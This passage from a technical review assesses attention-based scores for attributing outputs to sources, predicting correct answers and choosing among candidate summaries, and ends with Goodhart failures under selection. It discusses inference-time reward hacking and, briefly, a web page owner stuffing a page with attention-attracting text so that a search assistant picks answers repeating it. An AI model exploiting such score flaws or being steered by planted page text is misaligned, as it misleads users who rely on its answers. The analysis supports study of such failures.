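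| Score | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |
| Attention averaged over heads | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Attention with fitted heads | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

Removing the five regions with the highest average attention made the model's text roughly 25 to 30 percent less probable, compared with about 63 percent for the five that the fitted score ranked highest. Two methods that trace contributions through the network did nearly as well as the fitted score but were slower, taking about two seconds or more for every ten tokens.

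Random scores reach an LDS of 0.3, probably because they are all positive, so their sum is larger when more of the image remains, and the output is usually more probable then too. If so, most of the 0.40 for average attention also comes from how many regions remain, which makes it less impressive than it looks.

The coefficients that Kang and colleagues fitted carried over to new tasks less well than AT2's did on text. On document images, coefficients fitted on other document images had an LDS of 0.70, but those fitted on mathematics had an LDS of only 0.54. Fitting the coefficients on a mixture of all five kinds of task fixed this problem.

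A more serious problem for selection is that the predictions became less accurate when the model was reasoning toward a wrong answer. The decline began about a fifth of the way through the chain of reasoning, while accuracy stayed stable in chains that ended correctly. Kang and colleagues took their training features only from examples with correct answers, which may be part of the cause. A score that tracks influence well only in good candidates is hard to use for telling them from bad ones.

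### Attention sinks

Averages do so badly partly because many heads put much of their weight on a token with little content, called an attention sink. This is usually the first token in the prompt. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT suggest that punctuation and separators can also be sinks. In models that read images, sinks also appear on patches that show little of interest, according to the overview in *BOS Summary* (2026).

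*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks stop a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer mixes information from different positions, so after dozens of layers the tokens' vectors could become hard to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the first token changes the current token's vector very little.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how little the weight on a sink says about what the sink adds. They define a token's contribution as the share of the attention output that it supplies in the output's own direction:

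$$c_j = w_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

The first factor is the attention weight, the second compares the length of the token's vector with that of the output $o$, and the third, the direction term, is negative if the two vectors point in opposing directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 8 percent of the variation in the first token's contribution and 45 percent of the variation in the other tokens' contributions. Multiplying the weight by the direction term raised the figure for the other tokens to 83 percent, so direction matters a lot even for them.

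They then ranked tokens by different scores in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They removed the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide in every comparison. Weights multiplied by vector length did better, and the full contribution did best.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone left the sinks out of this test because deleting them does disproportionate damage. Shrinking just the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. They found that this vector points slightly against the other tokens' vectors, and suggest that it cancels the noise from many small weights. So a token can have a large weight and a large causal influence without carrying any information about the article.

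Sinks can reverse a ranking. Suppose that, for one summary, a head gives 0.60 of its weight to the first token, 0.25 to the article and 0.15 to the summary so far. For a second summary, the weights are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A program that counts the first token as part of the source scores the summaries 0.85 and 0.90 and picks the second. If it leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the scores are 0.63 and 0.50, and it picks the first. The first token is easy to leave out, but sinks on commas or image patches are harder to list in advance. Fitting a coefficient to each head partly helps, because a head that attends mostly to sinks will tend to predict little and get a small coefficient.

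### Attention within a chain of reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Deleting a sentence from the middle of the chain is a crude test of its importance, because later sentences may repeat or depend on it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to measure which sentences matter. The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate it) and ten hard math problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

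The first method is resampling. For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a replacement. They discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers. In one chain, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19.

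The second method uses attention. Bogdan and colleagues looked for "receiver heads", which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets through these heads from sentences at least four places later. The third method blocks attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change.

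The three measures agreed only weakly. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22 under resampling and 0.19 under blocking. Across pairs of sentences, the correlation between blocking and resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

A correlation of 0.22 is too low to justify relying on the attention score for a particular sentence. But the two causal methods agree no better with each other, so part of the problem lies in the causal measures themselves. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, while blocking is meant to isolate direct ones. Still, receiver-head attention correlated positively with resampling in 18 of the 20 chains.

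Bogdan and colleagues also tested the receiver heads by disabling them. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1 percent of the time. Disabling 512 of its 1,920 heads cut accuracy to 27.7 percent when they were the strongest receiver heads and to 37.3 percent when they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 48.8 percent for the receiver heads and 52.7 percent for the others, too close to tell apart. The receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but only when more than a quarter of the model's heads are disabled.

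Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. First, a sentence's position affects its attention score. Later sentences share a fixed total of attention weight with more text, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. Second, blocking attention puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the measured effect may come from the disruption itself.

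Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three smaller distilled DeepSeek R1 models and found that the answer attends substantially to the reasoning. Some of that attention means little, because certain heads in the early layers spread their weight almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, and a long chain of reasoning receives a lot of it just because it is long. In the middle layers, some heads' attention moved through the reasoning step by step as the model wrote its answer.

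These middle-layer heads were also better for finding the source of a mistake. One model wrongly stated that the constant term in an algebra problem was zero. Its attention, averaged over all heads, fell mostly on nearby words. One middle-layer head attended to an earlier remark that a different term was zero, giving it about five times as much weight as the average did.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. They built pairs of simple questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does, and copied the internal vectors of the decisive word in the reasoning from one run into the other. This moved the output up to about halfway toward the other answer. The influence appeared to pass from reasoning to answer in roughly the same middle layers. However, they did not check whether words with more attention had larger effects, so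 the experiment is evidence that the reasoning influences the answer, but not that attention scores measure that influence.

Written reasoning also complicates any score based on attention to the source. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), seven models weighed evidence spread over a sequence of letters. When they reasoned before answering, they used the letters more evenly, but attention from the final answer still fell mainly on the first and last letters. In two trials examined closely, the model had counted the letters during its reasoning, and the answer attended to those counts. A model that writes notes on an article before summarizing it could depend heavily on the article while attending mostly to its notes.

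### Attending to the evidence and still answering wrongly

For its tests on questions about images, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The deeper layers gave much more attention to that region than to the rest of the image, whether or not the model answered correctly.

*TRACE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models that answer questions about sound recordings. Instead of plain attention weights, it uses an attribution score, which credits stretches of sound for the answer. Between 67 and 73 percent of the wrong answers were based on the right sound. In two of the models, the right sound got more credit on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

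Higher attention to a passage can also accompany wrong answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. In all ten, the false claim received a larger share of attention when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference remained after an adjustment for the length of the claim.

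The layer also matters. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), users' requests contained a false statement that the model only sometimes corrected. When the model didn't correct the statement, its attention to it was about 0.6 times as high in the early layers as when it did, and 2 to 2.3 times as high in the late layers. An average over all layers would mix these opposite differences.

Probes of hidden states suggest that a model can carry the right information to its final layer and still not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where the model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 possibilities. In one setting, the probe recovered the correct value from the final layer 74 percent of the time.

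These failures limit how much any measure of influence can help with selection. Correct answers can also mislead, because a model can state a fact from memory that is also in the article. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested whether attribution scores could distinguish passages that supplied the model's knowledge from passages that repeated what it already knew. None of the three methods did better than chance.

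### Fitted heads, selected heads and plain averages

Choosing or weighting the heads also helps with another task, finding the documents that support an answer. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compared three attention scores on six models from the Llama and Qwen families. One gave all heads equal weight, one used only the 16 or 32 heads that best picked out relevant documents in 150 training examples, and the third was AT2. The selected heads and AT2 beat equal weighting for almost every combination of model and task.

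These results are only indirect evidence about causes, because a document can support an answer without influencing it. The attention scores were good at finding a document that contained the words of the answer, but worse at finding one that supplied an earlier step. For example, if one document names a country's capital and another answers the question by reporting a coup in that city, the scores are more likely to identify the second. The scores worked better on Llama models than on Qwen models, and they improved when Buchmann and Gurevych excluded the model's written reasoning.

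Fitted or selected heads are therefore a much better choice than a plain average for an attention score that tracks influence. Finding out whether a plain average is good enough for a given model requires deletion tests, and those tests also supply the data for fitting the heads, so there is little reason to use the average instead.

But even a well-fitted score may not be comparable between two outputs. AT2 and the image method both choose coefficients that maximize a correlation within each example, and that correlation stays the same if every score in the example doubles. The coefficients are therefore fitted to rank the sentences behind one summary correctly, but a total of 0.6 for one summary need not mean more influence from the article than a total of 0.5 for another. To rank summaries, researchers would need to fit the coefficients to the actual fall in log-probability when the whole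 article is removed, then test whether the resulting scores correctly order different candidate summaries of the same article.

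## How well attention patterns predict correct answers

A score can predict whether an answer is correct without measuring what caused the answer. On one set of trivia questions, for example, a small Llama model's short answers were right more often than its long ones, but cutting words from a wrong answer would not make it right. A score can also measure the cause without predicting correctness, because it can accurately identify the passage the model relied on even when the answer is wrong.

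The studies below test only whether attention weights predict correct answers. Researchers have a model answer many questions, compute a number from its attention weights, and check how often that number is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. They do not delete any text or choose between answers.

### How widely a head spreads its attention

A model might concentrate its attention on a few tokens when it has learned the relevant facts and spread it more widely when it hasn't. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure the spread of an attention head with

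$$t = 1 - \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. The result is 0 when one token has all the weight and close to 1 when many tokens share it evenly. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give 0.49, and three equal weights give 0.67. Because $t$ rises and falls with a standard measure of spread called Rényi entropy, this is a form of attention entropy. The selection score would be the average of $t$ over tokens and heads with a minus sign, since the researchers expect a wide spread to accompany errors.

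Ostmeier and colleagues base that expectation on how models learn. When a token's scaled query-key score rises slightly, its attention weight $w_i$ changes at a rate of $w_i(1 - w_i)$, and these rates sum to $t$ over all tokens. Training can therefore still change a head's attention weights quite easily when $t$ is high, but hardly changes them when $t$ is low. They suggest that heads with a low $t$ rely on associations that training has already settled.

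The test used 1,000 trivia questions and five checkpoints (saved stages of training) of the small open model OLMo-2-1B. For the tenth of questions whose correct answers gained the most probability between checkpoints, $t$ fell by about 0.0035 relative to the middle 80 percent, a statistically clear but very small difference. A low $t$ can also have nothing to do with knowledge, because a head that puts 0.95 of its weight on an attention sink has a $t$ below 0.1 whatever the question.

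Without any fitting, the score had an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, which covered trivia, questions that need several passages, medical exams, fact checking and mathematics. The best of six other untrained scores, an earlier one that also uses attention, reached 0.685. But the results varied a lot between models:

| Model | Attention entropy | Entropy of next-token probabilities | Model's stated certainty |
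|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 | 0.543 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 | 0.613 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that did not write out its reasoning before answering, attention entropy predicted correct answers barely better than guessing. Ostmeier and colleagues do not determine why.

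They also used labelled answers to fit a coefficient to each head. This raised the AUROC to 0.867 on new questions from the same datasets, about the same as a probe of hidden states. On datasets not used for fitting, the AUROC fell to about 0.74, no better than the plain average. Fitting clearly improved the tracking of influence, but it improved predictions of correctness only on questions similar to those used for fitting. The hidden-state probe's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets is 0.74 in the paper's main text but 0.62 in an appendix, so it is hard to say whether attention transfers better than hidden states.

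Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head's attention is from an even spread:

$$D = \log T + \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. $D$ is 0 when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more concentrated. Van Dijk averaged $D$ over the tokens of each answer and fitted a coefficient for each head, using Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions), 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA, and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

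On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, attention divergence scored 0.78, while two methods that sample several answers and measure their disagreement scored about 0.70. Van Dijk took the results for the two sampling methods from another paper. A hidden-state probe did slightly better than attention divergence on TriviaQA and worse on TruthfulQA. Van Dijk did not test the fitted coefficients on other datasets or models. There is reason to doubt that they would transfer, because the fitting procedure keeps only the most useful heads, and it kept no single head for all four datasets.

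The two studies also report opposite links between attention and errors. Ostmeier and colleagues associate errors with widely spread attention, but van Dijk found that extreme concentration was more common in wrong answers. The high AUROCs do not resolve this conflict, because a fitted coefficient can have either sign.

Text length may be part of the explanation, because longer text can raise both measures. Suppose a head always puts half its weight on one token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. As the number of other tokens grows from 10 to 100, $t$ rises from 0.725 to 0.748 and $D$ rises from 0.55 to 1.62. Although the head does the same thing in both texts, its attention counts as more spread out by $t$ and more concentrated by $D$. If wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone could associate errors with widely spread attention in one study and with concentrated attention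 in the other.

### Combining attention with token probabilities

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, started from a narrower pattern. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, it wrongly answered "a falcon". One attention head in layer 29 usually gave a high weight to the previous token, but that weight dropped sharply at "falcon". Right and wrong answers to other questions differed in a similar way. Averaging over all the heads in a layer hid most of the difference, and attention to tokens more than two places back was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

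Their method, RAUQ, selects one head in each layer of the middle third of the model, namely the head that gives the previous token the most weight on average. It then computes a confidence for each token of the answer:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the previous token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first token's confidence is its probability. Suppose the first token has a confidence of 0.9, the second has a probability of 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the head gives the first token a weight of 0.7, the second token's confidence is 0.66. If the weight is 0.2, the confidence is 0.30. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer in each selected layer, then uses the highest average as its measure of uncertainty.

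The researchers tested RAUQ on nine models and twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They mainly report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as they discard the most uncertain outputs, up to half of the total. The ratio is 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ranking. It works for summaries, which are rarely just right or wrong.

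On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ scored 0.413 on average, while an earlier method based on attention alone scored 0.069. Leaving out the prompt's tokens raised the earlier method's result to 0.101, and selecting attention heads as RAUQ does raised it to 0.144. Most of RAUQ's advantage therefore came after the researchers added token probabilities and carried confidence forward from token to token. On summaries by Gemma-2-9B, RAUQ beat perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, by just 0.017.

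RAUQ needs no labelled answers. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$ using a small sample and one model, then used that value for every model that had no instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests). For instruction-tuned models, they replaced the probability with an entropy-based measure and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives attention much less weight. Supervised methods did slightly better than RAUQ on data similar to their training data, but much worse on other data.

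None of this supports ranking summaries by their attention to the article, because RAUQ uses the attention weight on the previous word of the summary. In that head, more weight on the previous word leaves less for the article.

Token probabilities are harder to use when a model reasons at length before answering. A wrong answer can look certain because it follows directly from a mistaken step, and the probability of the whole text shrinks with every added word. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, use attention to pick out the few tokens of reasoning that matter. Starting from the answer, their method finds up to three earlier tokens with high attention weights, then repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no more in the reasoning. At each step it uses the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention. It keeps at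 most ten of the tokens it finds, choosing those whose internal vectors are most similar to the answer's. The model's confidence is then

$$\tilde{P} = \sum_{r \in S} P(\text{answer}, r \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $r$ is a version of the selected tokens and $S$ contains the original version plus a few others, about seven on average, each with one token replaced by a plausible alternative.

The table gives average AUROCs for nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. BBH is a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks.

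| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention chain | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.609 | 0.742 | 0.650 |

The attention chain ranks answers to the mathematics problems poorly, but it is better calibrated than the probability of the whole response. In a well-calibrated method, answers given 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 24 to 34 percentage points for the attention chain, compared with 45 to 50 for the probability of the whole response. Better calibration is useful for deciding whether to trust one answer, but it helps in choosing between answers only if it also improves their ranking.

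Li and colleagues also tried selecting tokens by similarity alone, without attention, on three of the smaller models, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. They did not fit the method to each dataset, so these results do not depend on labelled examples from the same task.

### Monitors for unfamiliar models

A practical problem with scores that use fitted heads is that a head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) computed each head's share of attention on the source for the same invented token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both models have a 32-by-32 grid of heads, but the correlation between the shares of heads in the same position was only 0.04. Coefficients fitted to one model are therefore almost meaningless in the other.

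LEMON is a neural network that processes a language model's attention weights and token probabilities while the model generates text. It treats the text as a graph in which tokens are points and attention weights are the links between them. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change LEMON's output, so it can't rely on a particular head's position.

The researchers trained LEMON on labelled outputs from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six models. The task was to find invented tokens in answers, summaries and descriptions of data. The better version of LEMON averaged an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.598 for token probabilities and 0.571 for source-attention features after an attempt to match attention heads across models. The source-attention features without that matching (0.515) and a hidden-state probe (0.514) were both close to guessing.

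LEMON also averaged 0.677 on ten further combinations of dataset and model from outside its training data, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Each test had only 53 to 100 examples, and token probabilities did better on Phi-4-mini.

Attention accounts for only part of this performance. The better version scored 0.656 without token probabilities, while a version of the network with token probabilities but no attention graph scored 0.645. The two signals are about equally useful alone and somewhat better together. An AUROC near 0.7 is modest, but it is better evidence that different models share a pattern than a higher score on the dataset and model used for fitting would be.

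### Deciding when a model should not answer

A system could also use a score that predicts correctness to decide when to abstain. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested this with scores based on the outputs, not on attention. The main one, semantic entropy, is calculated by sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. It fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, so the score could not separate them.

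The researchers then used one set of questions to choose a threshold for each score, aiming for an error rate between 5 and 30 percent among the questions the system would answer. They measured the actual error rate on other questions. With Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and a hidden-state probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but semantic entropy missed the target by 21.5 percentage points on average and the probe by 7.4. Combining them reduced the miss to 5.7 points. The combination usually helped elsewhere, but not reliably on difficult medical questions. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain.

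Attention scores may have the same weakness. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined wrong answers that RAUQ had rated as certain and found that most of them repeated common misconceptions. There is little reason to expect a model's attention to show uncertainty when the model repeats a false claim it has learned well.

### What else could explain the correlations

Answer length is the most obvious alternative explanation for these results. Van Dijk tested it for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, where ranking answers from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.64 and the fitted attention score reached 0.84. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the test covered only one model and one dataset. The highest AUROC, 0.95 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, came from answers limited to 256 tokens. A score that detected only length could do well there, because a long solution can be wrong simply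 by hitting the limit before it reaches the final number.

The attention entropy results have a similar problem. Ostmeier and colleagues limited answers to 768 tokens and removed truncated ones from the training data, but not from the test data. Qwen3-8B averaged about 505 tokens of reasoning per medical question, so it probably hit the limit fairly often. Truncation might also help explain why attention entropy did best on the Qwen models, which reason at length, and worst on Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't. The study has no control for length that could test this.

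Li and colleagues attribute the success of whole-response probability on mathematics to length, since wrong solutions were longer and longer texts are less probable. On BBH, where lengths were more balanced, it no longer outperformed the attention chain.

Question difficulty probably matters even more. Van Dijk computed attention divergence over the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, and still got an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 using only the answer's tokens. The hidden-state probe that Phillips and colleagues used also reads the model's state before it starts to answer, and its AUROC on TriviaQA averaged 0.80. Neither the prompt-only score nor the probe can contain information about mistakes the model makes while writing, so both must reflect which questions the model tends to get right. The answer's tokens add something in van Dijk's test, but they also attend to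 the prompt, so some of the 0.87 may come from difficulty too.

Models tend to attend more to nearby tokens, regardless of content. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight on the most recent token by 0.17 and the weight on the tenth most recent by 0.94, with intermediate factors for the tokens between them. They also ignore the prompt's first token, which is often an attention sink. RAUQ keeps distance constant by always using the attention to the previous token, but attention is still divided among more tokens as the answer grows. The attention entropy and divergence scores average over whole answers without correcting for position.

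Topic and type of answer are harder to rule out. Van Dijk found that names of people and places made up about 73 percent of the words with the most concentrated attention, while punctuation and words such as "the" were absent. An answer that names a person may therefore score differently from a yes or no, whether or not it is right. These studies report results for each dataset separately, so a score cannot succeed merely by separating medicine from mathematics, but it could still reflect that a model is better at geography than at sport. When Ostmeier and colleagues applied their fitted coefficients to new datasets, performance fell from 0.867 to 0.74, which suggests that a good part of what such coefficients capture is specific to a topic or format.

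None of these six studies compares several answers to the same question, which would hold difficulty, topic and prompt length constant. Five grade one answer per question from each model, so their results compare answers to different questions, and LEMON's tests compare individual tokens. This matters for choosing among eight summaries of one article. Attention within the prompt is identical for all eight, so the part of a score that comes from it can't change their ranking.

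Most of the studies also used the model's most likely answer, whereas best-of-N chooses among randomly sampled answers. When Ostmeier and colleagues sampled answers instead, the AUROC of their fitted score changed by at most 0.05 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On the medical questions, it fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this drop to the models, whose accuracy had fallen below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

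## What selection does to an imperfect signal

Best-of-N keeps only the candidate with the highest selection score. With 64 candidates, that score is typically in about the top 2 percent of those the model's outputs would get. A study of ordinary answers contains few examples from that range, so a score can look good in such a study and still be a poor basis for selection.

### The gain from a noisy score

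In the simplest model of selection, the score and the quality of the candidates for one prompt are jointly normal. Each follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. If both are in standard deviations (SD) from their averages, the expected quality of the winner is

$$E[\text{quality of winner}] = r \, m_N$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality, and $m_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ random draws from a bell curve. $m_N$ is 1.42 for 8 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen purely as an illustration, the gains are 0.71, 0.88 and 1.17 SD.

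In this model, any positive correlation helps, and more candidates never hurt. But the returns shrink quickly. Going from 16 candidates to 64 quadruples the amount of text generated and adds only 0.29 SD.

The winner's score also overstates its quality. With 16 candidates, the winner's score is 1.77 SD above average, but its quality is 0.88 SD above average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

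### A rare fault

The same model can also include a fault in which 2 percent of candidates are worthless but score 4 SD above average, perhaps because they copy out a long irrelevant passage and attend to the article throughout. An ordinary candidate almost never scores that high, so a faulty one almost always wins if the pool contains one. The chance that a pool of $N$ candidates contains at least one is $1 - 0.98^N$. The last column of the table counts a worthless candidate as 3 SD below average in quality. All the numbers are illustrative.

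| Candidates | Average quality of winner, no fault | Chance that a faulty candidate wins | Average quality of winner, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 28% | −0.19 |
| 64 | 1.17 | 73% | −1.86 |

Average quality peaks at four candidates. With 16, choosing by the score gives worse summaries on average than taking a single sample, and with 64 the program returns a worthless summary for nearly three-quarters of prompts.

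The fault would barely lower the AUROC. If half of the ordinary candidates count as correct, the AUROC is 0.73 without the fault and 0.70 with it, because few random pairs of candidates include a faulty one. Reading winners is a much better check, because about 73 of a hundred winners from pools of 64 are faulty, compared with about two of a hundred random candidates.

A checker that accepts or rejects candidates has a similar problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a program that returns a random accepted candidate and fails if the checker accepts none. Suppose the checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the model answers a hard question correctly 2 percent of the time. With four candidates, the program succeeds 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent if the checker never accepted a wrong answer. With 64 candidates, the figures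 are 27 and 69 percent. A test with few candidates can therefore make a flawed checker look nearly perfect. More sampling can't raise the success rate above about 27 percent, because only that share of the accepted answers is correct.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that how far selection falls short of the ideal depends both on how often the checker accepts correct and incorrect answers and on how well the model's samples cover good answers.

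### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the outputs away from what the model would normally write. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made that output, and then averages over the selected outputs. For best-of-N,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

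which gives at most 1.20 for 8 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

Many papers treated this expression as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time, but this only doubles its probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The bound is close to exact when the model rarely writes the same output twice, as with long summaries.

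Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected candidate beats a fresh sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94 percent for 16 candidates. But "beats" here means having a higher selection score, so a worthless candidate can still win if its score is high.

A small divergence gives little protection against a fault that the model already produces. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely, so a one-in-a-million fault stays rare. But choosing among 16 candidates can raise a fault's rate from 2 percent to 28 percent.

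### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

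Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If the score is quality plus a random error, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. For example, the highest-scoring of 16 summaries will tend to owe part of its score to chance, such as idle attention heads that happened to put their weight on commas in the article. No inexact score can avoid this, but in the jointly normal model it only reduces the quality gained by selection.

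Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between score and quality changes at extreme values. Ordinary summaries might put 40 to 60 percent of their attention on the article, and within that range more attention could go with fewer invented details. A summary with 90 percent may just be copying the article. The developer who fitted the score saw few summaries like that, but best-of-N favors them because it picks the highest score. The rare fault above is an example.

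Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where someone intervenes rather than only selects. Suppose a developer adds a constant to the query-key scores of all the article's tokens. Attention to the article rises in every summary, but this need not increase whatever made the high-attention summaries more accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also apply the term to selection. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and choosing answers by its score makes them longer but no more informative.

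In adversarial Goodhart, another party manipulates the score for its own aims. If a search assistant chose its answers by their attention to the sources, the owner of a web page could fill the page with text that attracts attention, so that answers repeating the page score highest. This can happen even if nobody trains the model on the score.

### When extreme errors cancel the gain

Noise can shrink the gain from selection or remove it, depending on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true quality plus an independent error, and study how the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If quality has no upper limit and the error has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, average quality keeps rising. If the error has a heavy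 tail, much heavier than that of quality, average quality falls back to that of a random output.

The difference comes from how a candidate is most likely to reach a very high score, such as 10. If quality and error both follow a standard bell curve, the chance that both exceed 5 is about ten billion times the chance that the error alone exceeds 10, so high scores usually come with high quality. If quality still follows the bell curve but the error has a heavy tail, with a $1/x^3$ chance of exceeding $x$, the result reverses. An error above 10 is then more than 400,000 times as likely as quality and error both exceeding 5, so a candidate with a score of 10 almost certainly has ordinary quality and a huge error.

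Selecting for high scores can lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, when the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality, quality falls as scores rise among the top scores.

Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so the share of attention on an article can't have a heavy-tailed error. Scores with no upper limit, such as those that multiply weights by vector length, lack this advantage. But if a rare fault leaves only worthless candidates with scores near the limit, selection will still choose one of them.

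Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails also assumes that the error is independent of quality, which they think is usually false in practice. In their example, the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within 1 SD of average quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. They say the average quality of the selected outputs approaches zero, though the arithmetic gives 1 SD. Either way, quality stops rising, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. An attention score that was precise for clearly good and clearly bad summaries but erratic for the rest would have the same problem.

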